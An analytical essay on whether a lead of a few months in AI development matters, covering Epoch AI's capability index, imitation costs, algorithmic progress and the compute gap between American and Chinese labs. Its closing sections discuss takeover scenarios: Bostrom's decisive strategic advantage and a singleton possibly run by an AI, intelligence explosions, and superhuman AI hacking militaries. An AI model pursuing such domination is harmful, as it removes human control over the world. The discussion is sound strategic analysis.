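# Fast followers in AI development and whether a lead of a few months matters

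## What a lead of a few months means

A fast follower in AI is a developer that reaches a capability soon after another developer first showed it. The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given date. A handful of American companies make these models, and other developers, many of them Chinese, trail by months rather than years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average.

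People disagree sharply about how much a lead of a few months matters. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put America's lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, postponed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks and called even this delay "very substantial". He reasoned that the American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to the Associated Press story that WPXI ran as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By contrast, a critic of American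 export controls on chips wrote in The Spectator Australia that reaching GPT-5 first might bring better boilerplate text but no military genius, and that getting there first "just wasn't going to matter in the long run".

In January 2026 Trump said that America led China in AI "by a lot", while experts spoke of a few months (Tuquero, 2026, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*). Both could be right, depending on what happens in that time. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "lead" to mean different measurements.

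### Who leads and who follows

The leading American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI also in contention. They mostly keep their best models on their own machines and sell access over the internet. The Chinese developers include large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups, such as DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

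Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model. The categories "Chinese" and "open" overlap but are not the same. Epoch AI's model table includes open-weight models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b), Google (Gemma 4) and the French company Mistral, while Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service. Companies also change their release policies. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho recounts how Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024 before his company began backing away from them, and how Baidu moved towards them after DeepSeek's success. A figure for how far "open models" trail can therefore change because one company changed its policy, even if what companies are able to build stays the same.

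American laboratories also follow one another. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several laboratories released their own versions within months.

### Compute, training and the index

Compute is the computing work used to train, test and run models. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in money spent on chips. In a training run, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and gradually adjusts its weights until its predictions improve. The first stage, pretraining, uses mostly text from the internet. The next stage, post-training, now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Laboratories call a set of tasks and its scoring an RL environment, and there is a market for these environments.

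AI developers have shifted much of their compute from pretraining to post-training. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7%. If that is roughly right, a follower today has to match the leader's trial and error in post-training more than its pretraining.

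To compare models with one another, much of the research on leads uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The underlying method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The version in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model *m* should get on a benchmark *b* as

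expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of results, and uses no information about release dates or compute.

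Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Its zero is therefore arbitrary, and it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences in score are still meaningful. A five-point gain is noticeable, but its effect varies by task. Going from 145 to 150 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, from 48% to 72%, and on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming, from 49% to 59%.

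### Time, level and cost

A lead can be measured in at least three ways. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on the same date. The cost of matching is what the follower has to spend to catch up.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 in Epoch AI's capability table, slightly under the 150 that GPT-5 had reached almost six months before. By the time Kimi appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.2, so the capability gap was 6 points. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, much more speculatively, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. A journalist could fairly write either that Moonshot was half a year behind or that it had nearly matched GPT-5 with a fraction of the compute.

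Cost is the hardest of these numbers to pin down. The final training run is only part of it, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs. Cost also depends on how far behind the leader a follower is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares followers to cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. A laboratory that waits a few months can use methods that others have already proven and buy training data and RL environments for far less. It may also train on the outputs of the leader's models, which is known as distillation. A follower can therefore usually shorten its lag by spending more, so a claim that it "caught up for a tenth of the price" is incomplete without the length of the lag.

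Time and level have a simpler connection:

capability gap = rate of progress × lag

A follower four months behind the frontier is as capable as the frontier was four months ago. The gap in capability is therefore the lag multiplied by the frontier's average rate of progress over those four months. The best ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The first row below uses that rate, and the others assume that the rate doubles.

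| Rate of progress (ECI points a year) | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 months | 5 points |
| 30 | 4 months | 10 points |
| 30 | 2 months | 5 points |
| 30 | 3 months | 7.5 points |

In the last row, the follower has cut its lag from four months to three, but it is further behind in what its models can do. This causes confusion, because one person may describe the lead as shrinking and another as growing when both are looking at the same two companies.

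A change of speed on this scale has happened before. Epoch AI found that the rate rose by 90% in April 2024, which implies a rate of about 8 points a year before then. At that rate, a four-month lag amounted to less than 3 points. A similar change may be happening again. The Associated Press reported that METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate covers one company and is not in ECI points, so it cannot be used directly in the formula.

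The relation can also be used to check published figures. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 15 points a year, 8 points should correspond to a little over six months. The mismatch comes mostly from Epoch AI's lenient definition of catching up, which counts an open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months, which is consistent with the 8-point gap.

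Score gaps on other scales need more care, because a percentage on one test does not translate into months or into a percentage on another test. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind on benchmark scores, a record low, with DeepSeek at 81.1 and Anthropic at 83.4 on the LiveBench test. Weeks later, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American models and a change in the index's method explain some of the difference between the two results.

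Nobody can know a lag until the follower catches up. *How far behind are open models* measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does. The result is the age of the frontier that followers have now reached. A government that wants to know when a foreign model will match today's best has to guess.

### Public and internal leads

All these figures date models by their public release. A laboratory may hold a better model than the ones it sells, so its internal lead can be longer than its public lead. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI* reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. Redwood, an AI safety research group, believes that competition later pushed companies to release models fairly soon after finishing them. However,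 *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its model Mythos for four months in 2026. The ChinaTalk article offers a personal estimate that adds two months to the American lead for this reason, since Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out.

The same multiplication applies inside a company. If it holds back its models for four months, insiders have a lead over outsiders of about 5 ECI points at the present rate of progress and 10 at twice that rate. The gap may therefore widen even if companies keep to their usual delays. The delays could also lengthen. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose AI meaningfully speeds up research has strong reason to keep that AI to itself.

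Amodei wrote that the Mythos decision had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a line quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. ChinaTalk treats such delays as part of America's true lead. The two accounts are compatible because a company that holds back a model gives up sales but keeps its lead in capability.

### Three reasons a lead might matter

The most familiar reason a lead matters is commercial. A better model wins customers until a rival sells something as good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The company's prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Investors did not seem troubled by the six-week delay, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9%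 higher on the day of the announcement. That is weak evidence because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

The strategic value of a lead lies in the power it gives one state over others. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions a belief common in Washington, that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, gains a durable and possibly permanent lead. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, meant something stronger, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Months may also be the wrong unit for measuring strategic strength. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real edge over China is having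 about nine times the AI compute.

A lead can also matter because it gives the leader time for caution. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development to leave room for safety and security work, and Amodei has written that it "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but he believes America's lead is usually only six to 12 months. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough to slow down, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Today's lag may also be the wrong basis for deciding. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) would rather ask what the gap would become if the leader slowed down, because some of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

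### Three views

One view is that followers catch up cheaply because the leader pays for the failed experiments and shows what works. On this view, a lead lasts only as long as the leader keeps spending to renew it.

Others think a lead of a few months can decide the race. If AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, a short lead could grow until no follower can close it.

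A third group cares more about how widely AI is used than about who has the most advanced model. For them, the winner is the country that gets capable AI working throughout its economy and armed forces, and a model a few months old may be good enough for that.

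## The view that followers catch up cheaply

People who think followers catch up cheaply argue that followers can avoid paying to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further and argues that pretraining large models is "not a durable competitive moat", meaning that it gives a company no lasting protection from rivals, because the training text comes mostly from the public internet and anyone can read the technical reports that explain how DeepSeek made its models cheap. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the more modest claim that leads in AI last months, so governments should not give up safety rules to gain one.

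### Copying costs less than inventing

Economists have measured how much less it costs to imitate a product than to invent one in other industries. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) compared what companies had spent inventing 48 new products with what a rival would need to spend on a legal imitation of each. The products came from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of them, so those figures came from experience. The inventing companies estimated the figures for the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long, according to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

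Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. About half of the products cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much to imitate as to invent. About one product in seven was no cheaper to imitate than to invent, often because the inventor had know-how from related products that its rivals lacked.

These figures support the view, but a saving of a third is much smaller than the tenfold savings that people claim in AI. This may be partly because the economists counted all of an imitator's costs, including the factory and the marketing launch, and copying an idea does not make a factory cheaper. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, adds that part of the spread came from differences in how much of the inventor's budget had gone on research. If copying mainly saves research, AI should be among the cheaper products to copy, because AI laboratories spend most of their compute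 on experiments, according to Epoch AI. This is a guess, though, because it applies findings about drugs and machine tools to software.

The economists' figure for time counts from the start of the imitator's own research, so a product that took its inventor three years would take an imitator a little over two. The imitator's lag also depends on when it starts. An AI laboratory often starts work on an idea before its rival has released anything, so its lag can be much shorter than the time it spent.

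A larger survey a few years later gave similar results. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked companies in about 130 lines of business what it would cost, and how long it would take, to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. A major new product without a patent is probably the closest match to an AI model. The typical estimate of the cost of duplicating one was 51% to 75% of the inventor's research budget in 58 of 127 industries, 76% to 100% in another 40, and half or less in only 18. The typical estimate of the time needed was one to three years in 89 of 129 industries, and a year or less in only 25.

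AI followers are fast by that standard. Epoch AI put the average lag for Chinese models at seven months, which would have placed AI among the quickest fifth of these industries. But nothing in the older research suggests that copying alone lets a company spend only a tenth as much, so the case that followers catch up cheaply has to rest on factors more specific to AI.

### Knowing that something works

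Most research ideas fail, and a lab cannot tell in advance which will work. When a rival shows that one works, the lab can drop the alternatives and put its people and chips on that one. Epoch AI's Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible.

His best example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics had built a rough equivalent called RoseTTAFold. They knew only the broad outline of the design, because DeepMind didn't publish the exact architecture or training methods until the day their own paper came out. On a standard measure of how well a predicted shape fits the real one, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Ho estimates that the academics used roughly half as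 much compute.

A team with few hints and no great amount of money therefore nearly matched AlphaFold 2 in seven months, though Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more efficient. The example is weak evidence about large language models, because AlphaFold 2 was cheap enough for an academic group to copy once it knew roughly what to do. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took about 20,000 times as much compute, so a company that wants to copy it may know exactly what to do and still lack the chips.

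Reasoning models are a closer parallel. Some of the laboratories that followed OpenAI's o1 within months used several times less training compute. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, the news greatly helped a competitor that was already close to the method. But OpenAI had kept o1 secret for months by then, so two weeks would be the time Anthropic took to copy the method, not the full length of OpenAI's lead.

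### How methods get out

A follower also needs to learn roughly how the leader did it, and this knowledge spreads unusually easily in AI. Abiri reports that developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly in 2023, up from 44.4% the year before. When Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outsiders were soon building on it. Workers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In one survey of workers with AI skills and one to five years of experience, a third had changed jobs in the previous year. A confidentiality agreement can stop them from taking documents or specific secrets, but researchers will still remember which approaches failed, and courts generally treat that sort of experience as the employee's own.

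Levin and colleagues asked companies to rate ways of learning about a rival's new product on a scale from 1 (useless) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning about a rival's new product | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Doing one's own research | 5.00 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.83 |
| Buying a licence | 4.62 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.08 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 |
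| Patent documents | 4.01 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.64 |

Hiring and publications, the channels that people mention most often in AI, ranked in the middle. The top answer was a company's own research. Doing research helps a company learn from others because experience with similar experiments lets it understand hints that would mean nothing to an outsider. A laboratory that cuts its research to save money may therefore also lose some of its ability to copy.

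Open publication changes this less than one might expect. A paper describes what worked with one company's data and hardware, and a follower still has to find out whether the same methods work with its own. Publication also helps everyone at once, including the leader.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Even if a follower never learns a rival's secrets, it can match an older model with less compute as network designs and training methods improve and data gets cleaner. Researchers call this "catch-up algorithmic progress" and measure it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that has already been reached. At 3x a year, matching today's best model will take a third as much compute in one year and a ninth as much in two.

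Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls vary widely. The lowest well-known estimate, about 3x a year, comes from earlier work by Ho and other colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a curve relating each model's skill at predicting text to its size, training data and date, and found that the compute needed for a given level halved about every eight months. Another common figure is about 6x a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has put the rate at 16 to 60x a year. It looked at models that reached a given score with less compute than any before them, and measured how quickly that record fell between 2023 and 2025.

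Much of the disagreement is about what to measure, and one dataset can produce nearly the whole range of estimates. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They report three different reductions in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The yearly rates in the last column are calculated from their figures and are rough because the exact dates are uncertain.

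| What falls | Fall over the period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed with the methods that developers share | 7.5x | about 3.5x |
| Least compute of any major developer's model at a low fixed score | 50x | about 6x or more |
| Least compute of any model at all at that score | nearly 8,000x | roughly 35 to 65x |

The first row shows how much the whole field improved. The other two track the record holder, and the record also improves for reasons other than better general methods. Some developers are more efficient than others. Some build small models that do well on one kind of test and poorly elsewhere, or train them on a stronger model's answers. Among several hundred models, a few will also do surprisingly well for their size by luck.

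A competent follower can use a better method than the average one, so a rate above 3x seems reasonable. But I would not expect 60x, because a company cannot match last year's best model across the board by specialising in one exam. The rate for broad capability is probably nearer the bottom of that range than the top, though the evidence does not give an exact figure.

Prices have fallen even faster than compute requirements have by most estimates. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index for the price of running a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT. The price per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of about 280x in 23 months, or 19x a year. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so they don't measure the compute needed for training. Abiri also repeats a technology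 website's figures for training, which show a much slower decline. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, or about 3x a year, and some of that drop must have come from better hardware.

### From a tenfold gap to a lag in months

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and wants to match a model that the leader has just released. If the follower's compute stays the same and it relies entirely on algorithmic progress, it has to wait until the model needs ten times less compute than it did. At a rate of *r* a year,

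months to wait = 12 × log(10) / log(r)

The last column of the table shows how much seven months of progress would narrow the tenfold gap. Seven months is Epoch AI's figure for the average lag of Chinese models.

| Progress per year | Months to close a tenfold gap | Gap closed in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 25 | 1.9x |
| 6x | 15 | 2.8x |
| 16x | 10 | 5x |
| 60x | 7 | all of it |

Only MIRI's highest figure for algorithmic progress would let the follower catch up in seven months. At 6x a year, progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of just under three in that time, so the follower has to find another factor of three and a half elsewhere. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index after less than six months, on about an eleventh of the compute. That is even harder to explain by algorithmic progress alone, which would have had to run at over 100x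 a year.

Followers can catch up quickly partly because their compute grows too. Grogan quotes an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. If the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year, and algorithmic progress cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three a year, its effective compute grows 12x a year. It can then match the leader's old model after 11 months instead of 25. If algorithmic progress is 6x a year, the wait falls from 15 months to nine.

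The leader's compute has been growing too. When the follower catches up with the old model, it still has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the leader has a better model. So a constant ratio of compute produces a constant lag in months, and a follower can keep matching last year's frontier indefinitely without narrowing the gap. Epoch AI's Ho has a similar, tentative explanation for the record. He guesses that the capability gap between America and China has not changed much because the overall compute gap has not either.

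Nine to 11 months is still longer than seven. Followers may close the difference by training on answers from the leader's models, or by starting work before the leader releases anything. Some may also be trying to match a model whose developer used compute inefficiently. An average compute gap can also overstate the gap for an important model, because a company with a tenth of the leader's total compute may put a larger share of it into that one model.

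### The objection from compute

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho mostly thinks such advantages are not enough. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A cheaper method makes up for this only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one. If both can use it, both become more efficient and the gap stays the same.

Ho first considers whether poorer laboratories might invent more, an idea with some merit. A company that is short of chips has a strong reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek came up with several good ones. A company about to start an enormous training run may prefer a recipe it knows will work. But testing ideas takes compute too, and some ideas help large models more than small ones. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was one of these. Rich laboratories can also pay more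 for talent. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which produced the Transformer and the first reasoning models, were not short of chips.

A rich laboratory can also copy a Chinese competitor by reading its papers, hiring the researchers who wrote them and downloading its weights. Ho also doubts that copying helps enough to make up for having far fewer chips. He cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. He admits that market value is a poor proxy for compute, but an effect of that size does not suggest that a company can manage with a tenth of its chips.

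Even if a follower understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release, it would also need perhaps three months to train its own. At the recent pace, the frontier moves nearly four points on Epoch AI's index in that time. However easily the follower learns how the new model works, its lag cannot be shorter than the training run unless it guessed correctly and started early.

The essay's strongest evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If they could copy finished recipes, they would have little need for so many experiments. This fits Levin and colleagues' finding that, in older industries, a company's own research was the best way to learn from a rival.

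I think this shows that copying is incomplete, but not that it saves nothing. Measuring how much a follower saves would require comparing what it spends on experiments with what the leader spent to make the same discoveries. Zhipu could use most of its compute for experiments and still spend far less on them than Anthropic does. The figures in the essay don't show how much of that difference comes from copying and how much from doing less.

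Ho thinks that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though he does not rule it out. His main exception is breakthroughs such as reasoning models, because they bring a large gain in efficiency all at once and others can copy them within months. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

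### The search for a secret sauce

Ho's argument depends on compute being the main difference between the best models and the rest. If the leaders were ahead because of methods nobody else knew, followers could not catch up by buying chips. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of such methods.

They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They then converted it into log-odds, the logarithm of the proportion right divided by the proportion wrong, because scores bunch up as they approach 100%. Their equation is

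log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term covers improvements that developers share. The developer term, or "secret sauce", covers whatever lets one company consistently get more from the same compute. It includes good data and engineering, but also training on a stronger model's answers, so not all of it is secret. The remainder is specific to each model.

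The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 85% would score about 72% with a tenth of the compute, all else equal. Dividing any other advantage in log-odds by β and raising 10 to that power gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period term rose by 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) gives the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress.

Compute accounted for most of the performance of frontier models. Its share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, which was more than enough to explain the whole improvement. Shared progress and company know-how added comparatively little.

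Among less capable models, know-how mattered much more. Small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match the results of the most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was only 2.3 times, which was not statistically distinguishable from no advantage, although the main analysis excludes reasoning models, including R1. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile for compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, so companies do not apply one reliable recipe every time.

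Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant in AI without superior access to compute. If they are right, a follower would struggle to reach the frontier through cleverness alone, and keeping secrets probably wouldn't be enough for a leader to stay there.

The frontier result warrants caution. Llama 2 70B was the best 2023 model in the study's data, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, used far more compute and got much better results. The 5,000-fold increase therefore compares a fairly modest open model with an enormous closed one. GPT-4.5 also did much worse than the equation predicts from its size. Either OpenAI used its compute poorly or the outside estimate of that compute is too high. The main patterns held when the researchers dropped the 16 models with such estimates, but this also removed some of the frontier models that the argument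 is about.

The rate of shared progress is even less certain. Applying the same formula to the study's results for the ten major developers alone gives a gain of about 2x over the period, which could easily be due to chance. Applying it to the larger half of those developers' models gives about 50x. In the main estimate, the entire gain comes before the middle of 2024. The 7.5 figure is therefore not a precise measurement, and it doesn't support any particular yearly rate.

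Finally, the study stops in March 2025 and excludes models that reason at length. When the researchers added ten such models, compute mattered somewhat less at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Grogan argues that the link between scale and capability has broken, because OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and got a better model. But post-training also takes compute, which a follower has to pay for too.

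### What the cheap catch-up view can answer

Someone who holds this view can accept most of this. Ho and Mertens's group are largely concerned with who reaches a new level first, and a follower that wants to match an old level doesn't need to be first. The calculation above assumed a permanent tenfold gap, and the follower was still only nine to 11 months behind before copying anything. That may be close enough for a company that sells a good model at a low price.

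The reply that copying goes both ways is also weaker than it looks, because a leader learns less from its followers than they learn from it. A follower knows that the leader's newest model is possible and has some idea of how it works, but nobody can tell the leader the same about its next model. Ho's own examples, AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models, both involve knowledge moving from leaders to followers.

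There is less evidence on how cheaply a follower can match a *recent* model. The 50-fold fall in the "secret sauce" study was for a score of 15% on an exam where GPT-4.5 got 85%. A model had already passed 15% in January 2023. Old and modest abilities may become cheap very quickly while those near the frontier stay expensive for a year or more. The price of matching the first ChatGPT is limited as evidence for the same reason.

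The view also depends on the compute gap staying roughly constant. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold a year, each factor of ten in compute between leader and follower adds 11 months to the lag, so a hundredfold gap would mean a lag of 22 months. Epoch AI's Ho thinks the gap could well widen over the next few years, because American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale while export controls and a shortage of domestic chips hold back Chinese companies. Smuggled or rented chips would help narrow the gap.

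## The view that a few months can decide the race

A follower can keep matching last year's frontier indefinitely as long as the leader improves at a steady pace. People who think a short lead can decide the race expect the pace to rise sharply. Their argument has four premises:

1. At some point AI will progress so fast that a few months make a very large difference in capability.
2. A follower cannot copy the leader or catch up within those months.
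3. The leader can turn the difference into lasting power.
4. The leader would do so.

The conclusion holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a 24% chance.

### Bostrom's comparison of leads and takeoffs

Nick Bostrom set out most of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to dominate the whole world, a standard that neither a company with most of the market nor a state with the strongest army would meet. A project with such an advantage might not use it. If it did suppress its rivals, the result would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

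In his account, a lead matters if it is long compared with the "takeoff", the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. To see how long leads usually last, he looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build in the twentieth century.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
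| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

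(The 36 months for the fusion bomb presumably run to the Soviet Union's first two-stage bomb in 1955, rather than to its simpler device of 1953.)

These gaps were between two rivals that spent heavily and, in many cases, spied on each other. Other countries took much longer. China tested a fission bomb 19 years after the United States and first launched a person into space 42 years after the Soviet Union. Leads in software may also differ from leads in bombs and rockets. Bostrom's closest example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics discovered its two central methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s, and outsiders did not know that Britain was ahead.

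The gaps in the table are longer than a takeoff of days or weeks and shorter than one of decades. In a very fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. In a very slow one, several projects would probably go through it together. Bostrom imagined a case in between, a takeoff that lasts a year. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, until the "crossover". The AI then does most of that work itself and becomes strongly superintelligent three months later. A leader that starts six months ahead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover.

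In this example, a leader more than three months ahead finishes its fast phase before the follower's begins. Whether recent lags are long enough therefore depends on how long the fast phase lasts, which nobody has observed.

Bostrom also gave a simple equation for how AI might improve after the crossover:

rate of improvement = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

Here *I* is the AI's capability, *c* is the constant contribution of human researchers, and the part in brackets is the total research effort. The second *I* reflects his assumption that improvements get easier to find as the AI gets better. He chose *c* so that people alone would double the AI's capability every 18 months. The next table applies his equation to a leader and to a follower that is four months behind and gets no help from the leader's work. Capability is scaled so that the leader's is 1 at the crossover.

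| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 17 | 25 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Just under 18 | 1,000 | 6 | about 170 |

The follower is exactly four months behind in every row. The gap in capability grows slowly for more than a year, and then nearly all of the widening happens in the last few weeks. If AI did develop like this, observers could not tell from a stable lag that the capability gap was about to widen sharply.

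Bostrom offered the equation only as an illustration, and its result depends mostly on the assumption that improvement gets easier. If the difficulty stayed constant, both projects would eventually grow exponentially and the ratio between them would settle at a fixed value.

### How large a lead later writers assume

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to America and China in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his example of a decisive military lead is the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead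 of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

This arithmetic holds for a lead of two or three years, but not for one of a few months. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of normal progress, while a four-month lead would be worth only a little over three. For a four-month lead to match the coalition's, progress would have to be 60 to 90 times faster than normal. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a century of technological progress in "just a few years". If that means four years, a four-month lead would be worth about eight years of normal progress.

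Aschenbrenner has a separate reason to think that "mere months" could be decisive. In a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly builds better AI, a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superhuman systems might be able to shut down an enemy's military by hacking, even before they were widely deployed. He wants democracies to have the lead so that they can impose safety rules on the rest of the world and slow down at critical moments without falling behind.

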